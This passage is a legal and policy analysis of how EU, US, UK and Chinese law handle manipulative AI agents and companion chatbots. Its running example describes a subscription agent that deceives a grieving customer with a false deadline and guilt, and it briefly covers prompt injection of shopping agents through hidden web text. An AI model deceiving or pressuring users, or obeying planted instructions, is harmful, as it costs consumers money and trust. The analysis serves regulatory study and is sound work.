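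The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The ban can also apply when nobody has that objective, if the system still has that effect. The Commission's example is a wellbeing chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. If the chatbot exploits individual vulnerabilities and pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could be expected to have a heart attack, the ban applies unless the provider took appropriate precautions.

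Borrowing from EU consumer law, the Commission also says that a technique need only be capable of distorting behaviour, judged on all the circumstances and the available science, and need not have done so yet. The article's wording supports this less clearly. It applies "reasonably likely" to the harm, but describes techniques as "causing" people to take a decision. A company could therefore argue that an authority relying on a technique's effect must find somebody who actually decided differently.

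Authorities should normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider a particular individual instead. This matters for agents because they can use a different tactic on each customer. Randomised trials can show whether a tactic works on average, but a case about one person will depend more on the transcript and on what that person did afterwards.

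### Significant harm and its cause

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts or can be undone, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether several effects add up. It sets no minimum financial loss or medical test. Bruises or temporary discomfort will usually fall below the threshold. Harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide, or that sells fraudulent products at great cost to its customers, can meet it.

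Two examples of companion apps in the guidelines show how important this condition is. Both apps are designed to seem human and respond to emotion. One makes its users dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour, so the ban may apply. The other increases engagement without any other manipulative practice or likely serious harm, so it remains lawful. Someone inspecting the two designs before release might struggle to tell them apart.

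To assess causation, the Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. Harm from outside events that a company could not foresee or control does not count. For example, a provider may be unable to predict that an event in a user's private life will make him depressed. This defence would be weaker if the company's agent had already learned about the event from the user and made use of it.

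### People the law treats as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability a person has because of age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", whether or not they use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The system must again materially distort behaviour, or have that objective, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

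The Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, a system that targets older people with deceptive offers, and one that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes. The social and economic situations covered include extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and may also include temporary ones such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. A harm that most adults could tolerate may be significant for a child or someone else in these groups.

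Loneliness and grievances do not count, because anyone may experience them. Article 5(1)(a) can still cover a system that exploits them, but only if the system meets all of that article's conditions, including the use of a prohibited technique.

This division makes sense for advertising that targets people by age or postcode, but less sense for conversational agents. An agent can learn within a few messages that someone is lonely, exhausted or recently divorced, and adapt to that. The person may be a prosperous, healthy 40-year-old who belongs to none of the protected groups but is very easy to influence at that moment.

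### The cancellation example

Suppose that Dana's subscription service operates in the EU. The ban covers it as a deployer of the agent. The false claim that her records would disappear that day deceived her, and the exception for hallucinations would probably not help a service that set a 5% cancellation target and took no precautions against false claims. The line about missing their talks might also count as manipulative, since it put emotional pressure on a grieving customer. Material distortion seems likely too, because a false deadline could lead a customer to stay who would have left if she had known about the 90 days. The causal link is plausible, as Dana's payments followed from her decision to stay. The case probably fails on significant harm, because she lost at most $180 over a year and the service could refund it. An authority would need evidence of something worse, such as serious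 psychological harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not help her, because bereavement is not a listed vulnerability and, like loneliness, can happen to anyone. That article also requires significant harm.

### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, enforce most of the AI Act. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, and the complainant does not have to be a victim. The ban took effect six months before the 2 August 2025 deadline for EU countries to designate these authorities, so a country could at first have had no one designated to enforce it. If a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the European Commission and the authorities in other EU countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system involves a prohibited practice.

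*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, expanded the role of the AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model or belongs to the same group of companies as the model's maker. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise separate businesses that deploy these systems.

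The Omnibus also spelled out the AI Office's powers to inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system and require the company to keep relevant data. The last power could be valuable in a manipulation case, because investigators may need the original transcripts and the same version of the model. The Office must reply within four months if a national authority asks it to act. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

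The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the cap for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. A subscription service with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €700,000.

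It is unclear how far authorities have used these powers against manipulation. The European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, mentions no case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). This is weak evidence that none exists, because the release is about other bans and a national authority may be investigating without publicity.

In the same release, the Commission wrote that individuals and organisations can enforce the new bans directly in court. This is hard to reconcile with Gardhouse and colleagues' view that people who are harmed cannot sue under the AI Act itself. The Commission gave no legal basis in the release and may have meant actions under national law. Whether or not people can sue under the Act, the same probably applies to the bans on manipulation, which are in the same paragraph of the Act.

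### What the Digital Omnibus added

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. In these provisions, "manipulates" means altering the material, not influencing people. The Omnibus left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged.

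The new bans are still interesting as a model because authorities do not have to prove significant harm in each case. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to produce the material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An investigator can largely test the second condition by using the system.

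A similar rule for manipulation would work fairly well when applied to developers, since an investigator could run the same conversation many times and see how often a false deadline appears. It would work less well for deployers, because under the new bans a deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A service that wanted fewer cancellations but never told the system to lie could say that manipulation was not its purpose.

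### Whether the threshold is too high

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the bans set a high threshold with some "highly subjective elements". For example, the European Commission considers subliminal techniques to include those that influence how people form values and opinions, which could be hard to apply in practice. The Forum also notes that "significant harm" is narrower than the "significant effect" that triggers EU data protection rules on automated decisions. Profiling voters for political advertising could have a significant effect on them without causing significant harm.

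The complaint about subjectivity is partly right. A trial with a control group can measure whether a technique changes decisions, but it can't establish when an impairment becomes "appreciable" or a loss "significant". Courts often apply words like these and clarify their meaning as they decide more cases. Until then, companies have to rely on examples, and the Commission's are mostly extreme: encouraging suicide may be prohibited, and recommending cheerful songs is not. These examples are much less helpful for assessing an agent that pressures customers into keeping a subscription or buying a more expensive one.

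The more serious criticism is that the ban may miss small harms to many people. If a false deadline costs 100,000 customers $180 each, the company gains $18 million, but no customer suffers a large loss. The Commission's guidance lists the number of people affected as a factor in deciding whether harm is significant, but it also says that the individual effects should always be "material and significant". If the second statement is applied strictly, small losses don't count as significant harm, however many people suffer them.

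Article 5(1)(a) gives some support to adding many people's small losses together when judging whether harm is significant, because it refers to significant harm to a "group of persons". That seems the better reading, since an agent can repeat the same tactic across a company's whole customer base at almost no extra cost. But the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. An authority that fined a company for many small losses should therefore expect an appeal.

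The main defence of the high threshold is that a lower one would catch ordinary advertising. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But the Commission describes manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases, and much advertising does this. For example, a shop prices a shirt at €19.99 in the hope that customers will think of it as closer to €19 than €20. Without a harm threshold, the shop's lawyers would have to argue about whether this pricing appreciably impairs an informed decision, with 7% of turnover at stake.

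This defence is convincing for techniques that are close to normal salesmanship, but much weaker for false statements of fact. Advertisers do not need to lie about when a company will erase someone's records. Lawmakers could keep Article 5's high threshold for emotional pressure and lower it for false claims that an AI system makes to a customer. The best argument against this change is that EU consumer law already prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

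### Banning the process instead

Article 5(1)(a) partly regulates process, since it covers only certain techniques, but it does not ban them unless they cause or are likely to cause a harmful outcome. A law that regulated process alone would ban the techniques whether or not they worked. The EU's Digital Services Act contains a narrow rule of this kind, which bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The European Commission says that such dark patterns fall under the AI Act only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

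The two approaches lead to opposite results when manipulation benefits people. In the Commission's view, a therapeutic chatbot may lawfully use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A strict ban on the process would prohibit the chatbot unless users had agreed to the techniques in advance. Consent already matters in another of the Commission's examples, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques openly and lets users choose freely whether to accept them. Consent seems a better reason to allow such techniques than a good outcome, because it leaves the decision with the person the system is trying to influence.

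Breaches of a ban on the process would also be easier to prove in some respects, because an inspector could find one in a transcript without showing what the customer lost or what she would otherwise have done. But inspectors would have to agree on what counts as manipulation, which was difficult in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Even the model that they told not to deceive anyone used manipulative tactics in some of its replies. If every such reply broke the law, almost any company with a persuasive agent would be breaking it, and the authorities would have to choose whom to pursue.

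Lawmakers could reduce this problem by banning a short list of specific tactics, such as inventing a deadline or making someone feel guilty for leaving, and setting fines far below those in Article 5.

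## Consumer protection law applied to AI agents

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned a list of sales tactics since 2005. For example, a trader may not rush a customer by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, or tell her that he will lose his job if she does not buy. A trader who uses a listed tactic breaks the law whether or not it works. The directive has general tests for other tactics, and US law has similar ones. Authorities mostly apply these tests by looking at how a practice is likely to affect a customer's decision. They do not have to prove that the trader meant to deceive anyone, and they rarely have to prove serious harm, which the EU's AI Act requires.

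Consumer law is the most readily available tool against an AI agent that manipulates customers. It already applies to the businesses that deploy agents, and applying it doesn't require finding out what a language model internally represented as true.

### The tests in EU and US law

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The table sets out the main tests in both systems.

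| Test | What the trader does | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: misleading action | Gives false information, or deceives the average consumer through the overall presentation, even if each fact is correct | Likely to cause a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken |
| EU: aggressive practice | Uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice | Likely to cause a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken |
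| US: deception | Makes a statement or omission, or uses a practice, that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably | Likely to affect the consumer's choices or conduct regarding a product |
| US: unfairness | Any practice | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh |

A "transactional decision" in EU law includes deciding whether to keep a product or exercise a contractual right, so the term covers a customer's decision to cancel. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, confirms that the current rules apply before, during and after a transaction, and to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. The directive also prohibits omitting important information, so it can cover statements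 that are true but misleading, which lie detectors tend to miss.

A Hungarian case shows how little an authority has to prove to establish a misleading practice. A customer of the cable company UPC wanted to switch providers and asked when his paid-up period ended. The company gave him the wrong date, so he paid two companies for the same few weeks. The amount in dispute was about €18. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a false statement of this kind is a misleading practice even if the company made it by accident and to only one customer, and even if that customer could have found the right date himself.

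By the same reasoning, a company whose agent hallucinates a cancellation rule is in the same position as one whose agent lies about it. Authorities can consider the scale of a breach when they set a penalty, so a company whose agent makes one mistake in a million conversations may face a smaller one.

The American tests also do not depend on intent. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. The unfairness test is more demanding because it requires substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act leaves that point in doubt. Emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC's test.

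### The cancellation example

Under EU law, the claim that Dana's records would disappear that day is probably a misleading action, because it was false and was likely to make an ordinary customer keep paying. After the Hungarian case, the service could not defend itself by showing that the agent had guessed or that Dana could have looked up the 90-day policy. The agent's line about missing their talks is harder to classify. It might be an aggressive practice if the service exploited a misfortune it was aware of, but that depends on whether Dana had mentioned her bereavement and whether a company is "aware" of something a customer told only its agent. Under US law, the false claim is probably deceptive, since a reasonable customer would trust a company's own agent about the company's records. It may also be unfair if many customers lost money in the same way. The emotional line alone is probably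 not unfair, because any injury from it is mainly emotional. Under both systems, the service is responsible for what its agent told Dana, even if the false deadline came from the developer's training.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, that keeps its substance. A directive takes effect through national laws, so the EU has 27 versions of these rules, while a regulation applies directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) identifies enforcement as the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

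The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may change it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a German collection of expert reactions, gives a timetable under which the whole Act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

Article 10(1) would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a ban in almost the same words, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the directive covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a small subscription service.

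It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover what an agent says. People usually think of an interface as screens and buttons, so a company could argue that its agent's sentences are content rather than design. The better argument seems to be that the conversation is the interface in a chat, and that the company "operates" it. Either way, a false statement could be a misleading action, because the Act keeps that test.

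The Act would also extend the list of practices that are always unfair. The new list has 62 items, ten of which are dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, either of which an agent can do in a single sentence.

Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add dark patterns to the list through delegated acts, which are faster than new legislation. This would help if agents developed tactics that nobody had thought to ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think the Commission should be able to update the whole list, including offline practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether outright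 bans are an "essential element" of the law, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature.

In cross-border cases, the maximum fine that national authorities can impose would still have to be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) links this higher fine to a separate enforcement reform that the Commission proposed the same day. The Commission would act only against widespread infringements with an EU-wide dimension, so national authorities would still handle services that operate in one country.

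### Customers in a vulnerable moment

The current directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposed Act would cover disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement fits this wording well, although the AI Act does not list it as a vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances.

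The words "of such gravity" may still exclude many of the people whom an agent could exploit. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on the situation and can come from money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness. A court might accept that grief impairs judgment but hesitate over a customer who is merely tired.

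The Commission also left out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which its preferred option in the impact assessment had included. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health. An agent could learn from a conversation, without using any such sensitive data, that someone's husband has died.

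Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the Act leaves too much work to consumers. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission decided against turning such features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. An off switch is particularly weak protection against a companion chatbot because the people who most need it may be the least willing to use it.

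In *Digitalregeln*, the law professor Christoph Busch is more positive and calls the proposal the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. He praises a rule that lets a free trial become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly confirms it at the end of the trial. But the rule does not cover trials that cost a token amount, so a company could avoid it by charging €1.

### Agents that shop for a consumer

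Many companies now offer agents that work for the buyer. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products, and estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. Busch wrote the paper for a series by the think tank CERRE, which received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

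The Digital Fairness Act would regulate these agents in two articles. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. The definition includes simple programs that reorder household supplies. Article 26 would then require a trader that offers such a system to consumers to do the following:

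- On first use, ask the consumer to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts (such as those above a price she sets), or none.
- Let her change this choice at any time.
- Give her the key information about a contract before asking her to confirm it.
- Disclose any payment the trader receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest, and obtain her confirmation whatever setting she chose.

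Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information when both buyer and seller use automated systems. Article 26 would not apply to financial services.

The duty to disclose conflicts, in Article 26(4)(b), is the strictest of these. Suppose a consumer lets her agent buy anything under €50 without asking. If the agent's supplier earns commission from a shoe shop, the agent must still ask her before it buys €20 sandals there. An agent funded by subscriptions could complete the purchase on its own. Legal 500 expects the duty to favour suppliers without conflicts of interest. The duty could also produce so many requests for confirmation that people approve them without reading.

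Article 26 protects consumers from the company that supplies the agent, but a shop can also mislead the agent. Busch thinks agents may resist some tricks that work on people, such as countdown timers and attempts to shame people who decline an offer. He calls this benefit plausible but unproven, because research has not settled whether language models share human biases. Agents also have weaknesses that people don't. A shop can alter a photo in ways that people do not notice but that make the agent misidentify the product. It can also hide instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a hotel could add invisible text telling agents to ignore cheaper rooms.

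The EU's dark-pattern rules protect human consumers, but the EU has no equivalent rules to protect the agents acting for them. Busch counts this among the most glaring gaps in EU consumer law. If a hotel used hidden text to influence agents and people could not see it, the hotel could argue that the text was not likely to deceive the average consumer. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act also refers to deceiving or manipulating "consumers", so the hotel could make the same argument under the new law.

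A court might reject that argument because the consumer pays for the wrong room and her agent acts on her behalf, so deceiving the agent distorts her purchase. According to Legal 500, a US federal appeals court accepted a similar premise in a dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent Comet. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under a computer-crime law. But the case was about access, not deception, so it would be safer for lawmakers to state that misleading a consumer's agent counts as misleading the consumer.

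Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce. An investigator could send the same agent to the hotel's page 500 times with the hidden text and 500 times without it, then compare the rooms it books. A trial with human customers would take far longer. The agent's supplier should still be responsible under the rule, because it is usually better able than the consumer to protect the agent against hidden instructions.

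Existing protections can also disappear when agents stop using websites designed for people. EU law requires a button that tells the consumer she will have to pay for her order. If her agent deals directly with the seller's software, the button never appears. Busch suggests building the legal requirements into the technical standards that agents use to communicate, for example by including a standard command for withdrawing from a contract. This would work only once it is clear which standards businesses will adopt. Busch therefore recommends starting by issuing guidance and closing the most urgent gaps, but warns that acting too late is now a greater risk than acting too early.

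### Enforcement so far

Authorities can act against agents under existing laws. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on agents in March 2026, and Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. According to another law firm, TLT, the CMA warns that an agent that systematically misstates cancellation rights could quickly harm many consumers. Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* gives a similar example, in which an agent wrongly tells a customer that her 14-day right to withdraw has expired. The guidance is not binding, but Davey and Derkacz conclude from it that a company will not be able to use its agent's autonomy or complexity as an excuse.

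The largest relevant American case involved a website rather than an agent. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard for them to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC usually can't obtain a fine for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it also relied on a law that requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. An agent that argues with every customer who tries to leave might also fail to provide a simple way to cancel, even if everything it says is true.

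The most prominent cases about AI concern what a company said about its product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued it in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

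The states allege that OpenAI's own claims about safety were deceptive, so they can compare those claims with what the product did and do not have to prove that any particular reply was a lie. This approach is weaker against a company that makes no specific promises. A subscription service that never advertised its agent as honest could be sued only over what the agent told customers or how it treated them.

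In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC used its power to study an industry, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. It can use what it learns to open investigations, and internal test results would be especially valuable because outsiders can't otherwise see them.

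### When every message is personalised

EU authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may still impair this consumer's decisions. The standard works well for advertisements that everyone sees and for false statements of fact, which can mislead almost anyone, but less well when an agent applies emotional pressure only to the customers most likely to give in.

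Suppose a guilt trip would keep 20 of every 1,000 departing customers if an agent used it on all of them. Fifty of those 1,000 are lonely, and the message would keep 15 of them. An agent that learned to use it only on lonely customers would therefore get most of the benefit while leaving almost everyone else alone. An authority that tested the message on a representative sample would find that it has little effect.

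The authority could instead judge the practice by its effect on lonely customers, but the current directive allows this only if they are a clearly identifiable vulnerable group and the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. If the agent selects customers from subtle cues in their messages, the deployer may not know that the group exists. A better test would compare the retention rate of customers who received the message with that of similar customers who did not. The deployer's logs might contain enough data for this comparison, particularly if it had tried different retention messages on different customers.

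### Conversations that regulators cannot see

Dark patterns on websites are easy to inspect because many visitors see the same page. The European Commission and national authorities checked 399 online shops and reported in January 2023 that 148 had at least one of three kinds of dark pattern. An agent writes a new message for each customer, so there is no public page to check.

Investigators can pose as customers, but they may need many attempts. If an agent invents a deadline in 1 of every 50 cancellation chats, 20 test chats would miss it about two thirds of the time. Investigators would need about 150 chats for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even 150 may not be enough if the agent uses the tactic only on people who have confided in it for months, since an investigator's new account has no such history.

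Complaints are not a reliable way to detect deception by AI agents. A customer who believes an agent's false claim that her records are about to disappear has no reason to complain, and may never learn that the claim was false. People who do object may struggle to find out what happened. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warns that users may struggle to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund, because agents risk becoming "black boxes".

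The best evidence is usually in the deployer's logs. EU authorities can already require a trader to prove that its factual claims are accurate, so once they have a transcript, the service would have to show that the deadline was real. Making sure the transcript still exists is harder. Lawmakers could require companies to keep cancellation and complaint chats for a fixed period and let authorities examine a random sample. The rule would need limits on who can read the chats and for how long, but it would be far less intrusive than storing every conversation a person has with an AI companion.

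### Manipulation with nothing to sell

Consumer law applies to commercial practices, which EU law defines as conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. It does not cover a political campaign whose agent misleads voters, because the campaign is not selling them anything. It also applies poorly to a chatbot that leads a user to believe a conspiracy theory without trying to make money from the belief. US law has a similar limit, since a statement counts as deceptive only if it is likely to affect what people do about a product.

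The Digital Fairness Act would narrow the gap for free services by making clear, in Article 3(3), that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This could cover the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which used guilt or curiosity to keep people chatting after they had said goodbye. An authority could act even if the app had not persuaded anyone to buy a subscription, but it would still have to show that the tactic was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair.

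A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) goes further. It recommends adding a category of "digital commercial practices" that covers all the influences, designs and interactions people encounter online, and treating the exploitation of someone's digital vulnerability as a failure of professional care. These changes would catch more manipulation, including some with no clear link to a purchase. But if the category covered every online influence, consumer agencies could end up judging political arguments and religious appeals. They have much more experience deciding whether a shop misled its customers than whether a chatbot changed someone's politics unfairly, and many people would not want a government body to judge political influence.

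## Rules for companion and human-like chatbots

Consumer law applies only when something is for sale. A companion chatbot, built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user, can influence someone for months without selling anything beyond the conversation. China and a growing number of US states have therefore written rules that apply to chatbots because they behave like people. An authority using these rules must show that the chatbot is human-like enough to be covered, but not that a statement was false or that a customer lost money. Lawmakers define "human-like" in very different ways.

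### How each law defines a human-like chatbot

China's definition is the narrowest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the country's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve US states had passed by September 2026. Most apply to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship, but five states use broader wording. New York has since enacted a second law, S9051B, that goes further.

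| Law | Chatbots covered | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Those that simulate personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction | Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction |
| Most of the twelve state laws | Those with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several interactions | Business uses (except in Hawaii) and other narrow functions |
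| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that "simulates human conversation and interaction" | Business uses and other narrow functions |
| New York's S9051B | Any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Customer service, research, technical help and similar uses, if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else; internal business use |

Suppose a company offers teenagers a chatbot that helps with algebra and also talks with them about their day if they want. China's Measures would probably not apply unless these conversations became a continuing emotional exchange. Connecticut's law might apply from the first conversation. The company could not rely on the exceptions in New York's law, because the chatbot can discuss subjects other than algebra.

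A broad definition has the clear advantage of covering general assistants that people use as confidants. Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose death in 2025 led to much of this legislation, had been talking to ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant. A law limited to products sold as friends or partners could miss a case like his.

### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 8 prohibits providers from "excessively catering" to users, making them emotionally dependent or damaging their real relationships. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the article does not require the harm to be significant, and it protects adults as well as children.

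The same article prohibits content that spreads rumours, harms national honour or violates "socialist core values". The authorities can use the same rules to protect lonely people and to censor what chatbots say about politics. A democracy could copy the provisions on manipulation without these prohibitions.

A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace administration before launch. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if the service may threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment covers training data, users' ages, usage time and complaints, and how the provider recognises and responds to users in extreme states. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

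Several rules address dependence. Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display pop-up reminders that the content comes from AI, and a reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and may not use further conversation to obstruct the exit. This would rule out the manipulative farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

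Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot isn't real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Providers have lighter duties toward older users. They must display risk warnings, give guidance on healthy use and respond promptly to requests for help.

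If a provider detects a threat to someone's life or a risk of major financial loss, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To detect these risks, it has to monitor very private conversations. In an interview for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan says regulators will have to keep working on how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy. Xin also thinks the principles still need to be translated into auditable product designs and code.

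In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also object that the Measures define their main concepts loosely, leave the position of some regulated companies unclear and use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They propose taking a user's mental condition into account. This would help a grieving adult, who gets no special protection from rules based on age.

The fines are small enough for a large company to afford easily. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about $1,500 to $15,000), and one that endangers life or health and causes harm faces at most RMB 200,000 (about $30,000). The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or stop the service altogether is a much stronger deterrent.

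### What the twelve state laws require

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts China's approach with that of the US. According to the paper, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The comparison relied on China's draft rules and the earliest New York and California laws, which the paper describes fairly well. New York's first law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). But later state laws regulate the relationship between user and chatbot, at least when the user is a child.

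The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All except New York's first law and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. Providers generally have to take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, avoid rewards, such as points, that keep children chatting, and stop the chatbot from manipulating them emotionally, for example by discouraging them from asking an adult for help. Providers must also give parents control over privacy settings and screen time.

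In most states these duties apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. That gives companies some incentive not to check users' ages closely. Colorado and Georgia reduce this incentive by requiring commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia requires them only where they are proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Some also cover eating disorders or threats of violence. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon providers must use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. This seems useful, because repeating the number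 is unlikely to help someone who has already ignored it.

Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The law is unusual because it does not focus on whether the provider took reasonable measures. Tobey and colleagues note that its list of harmful interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

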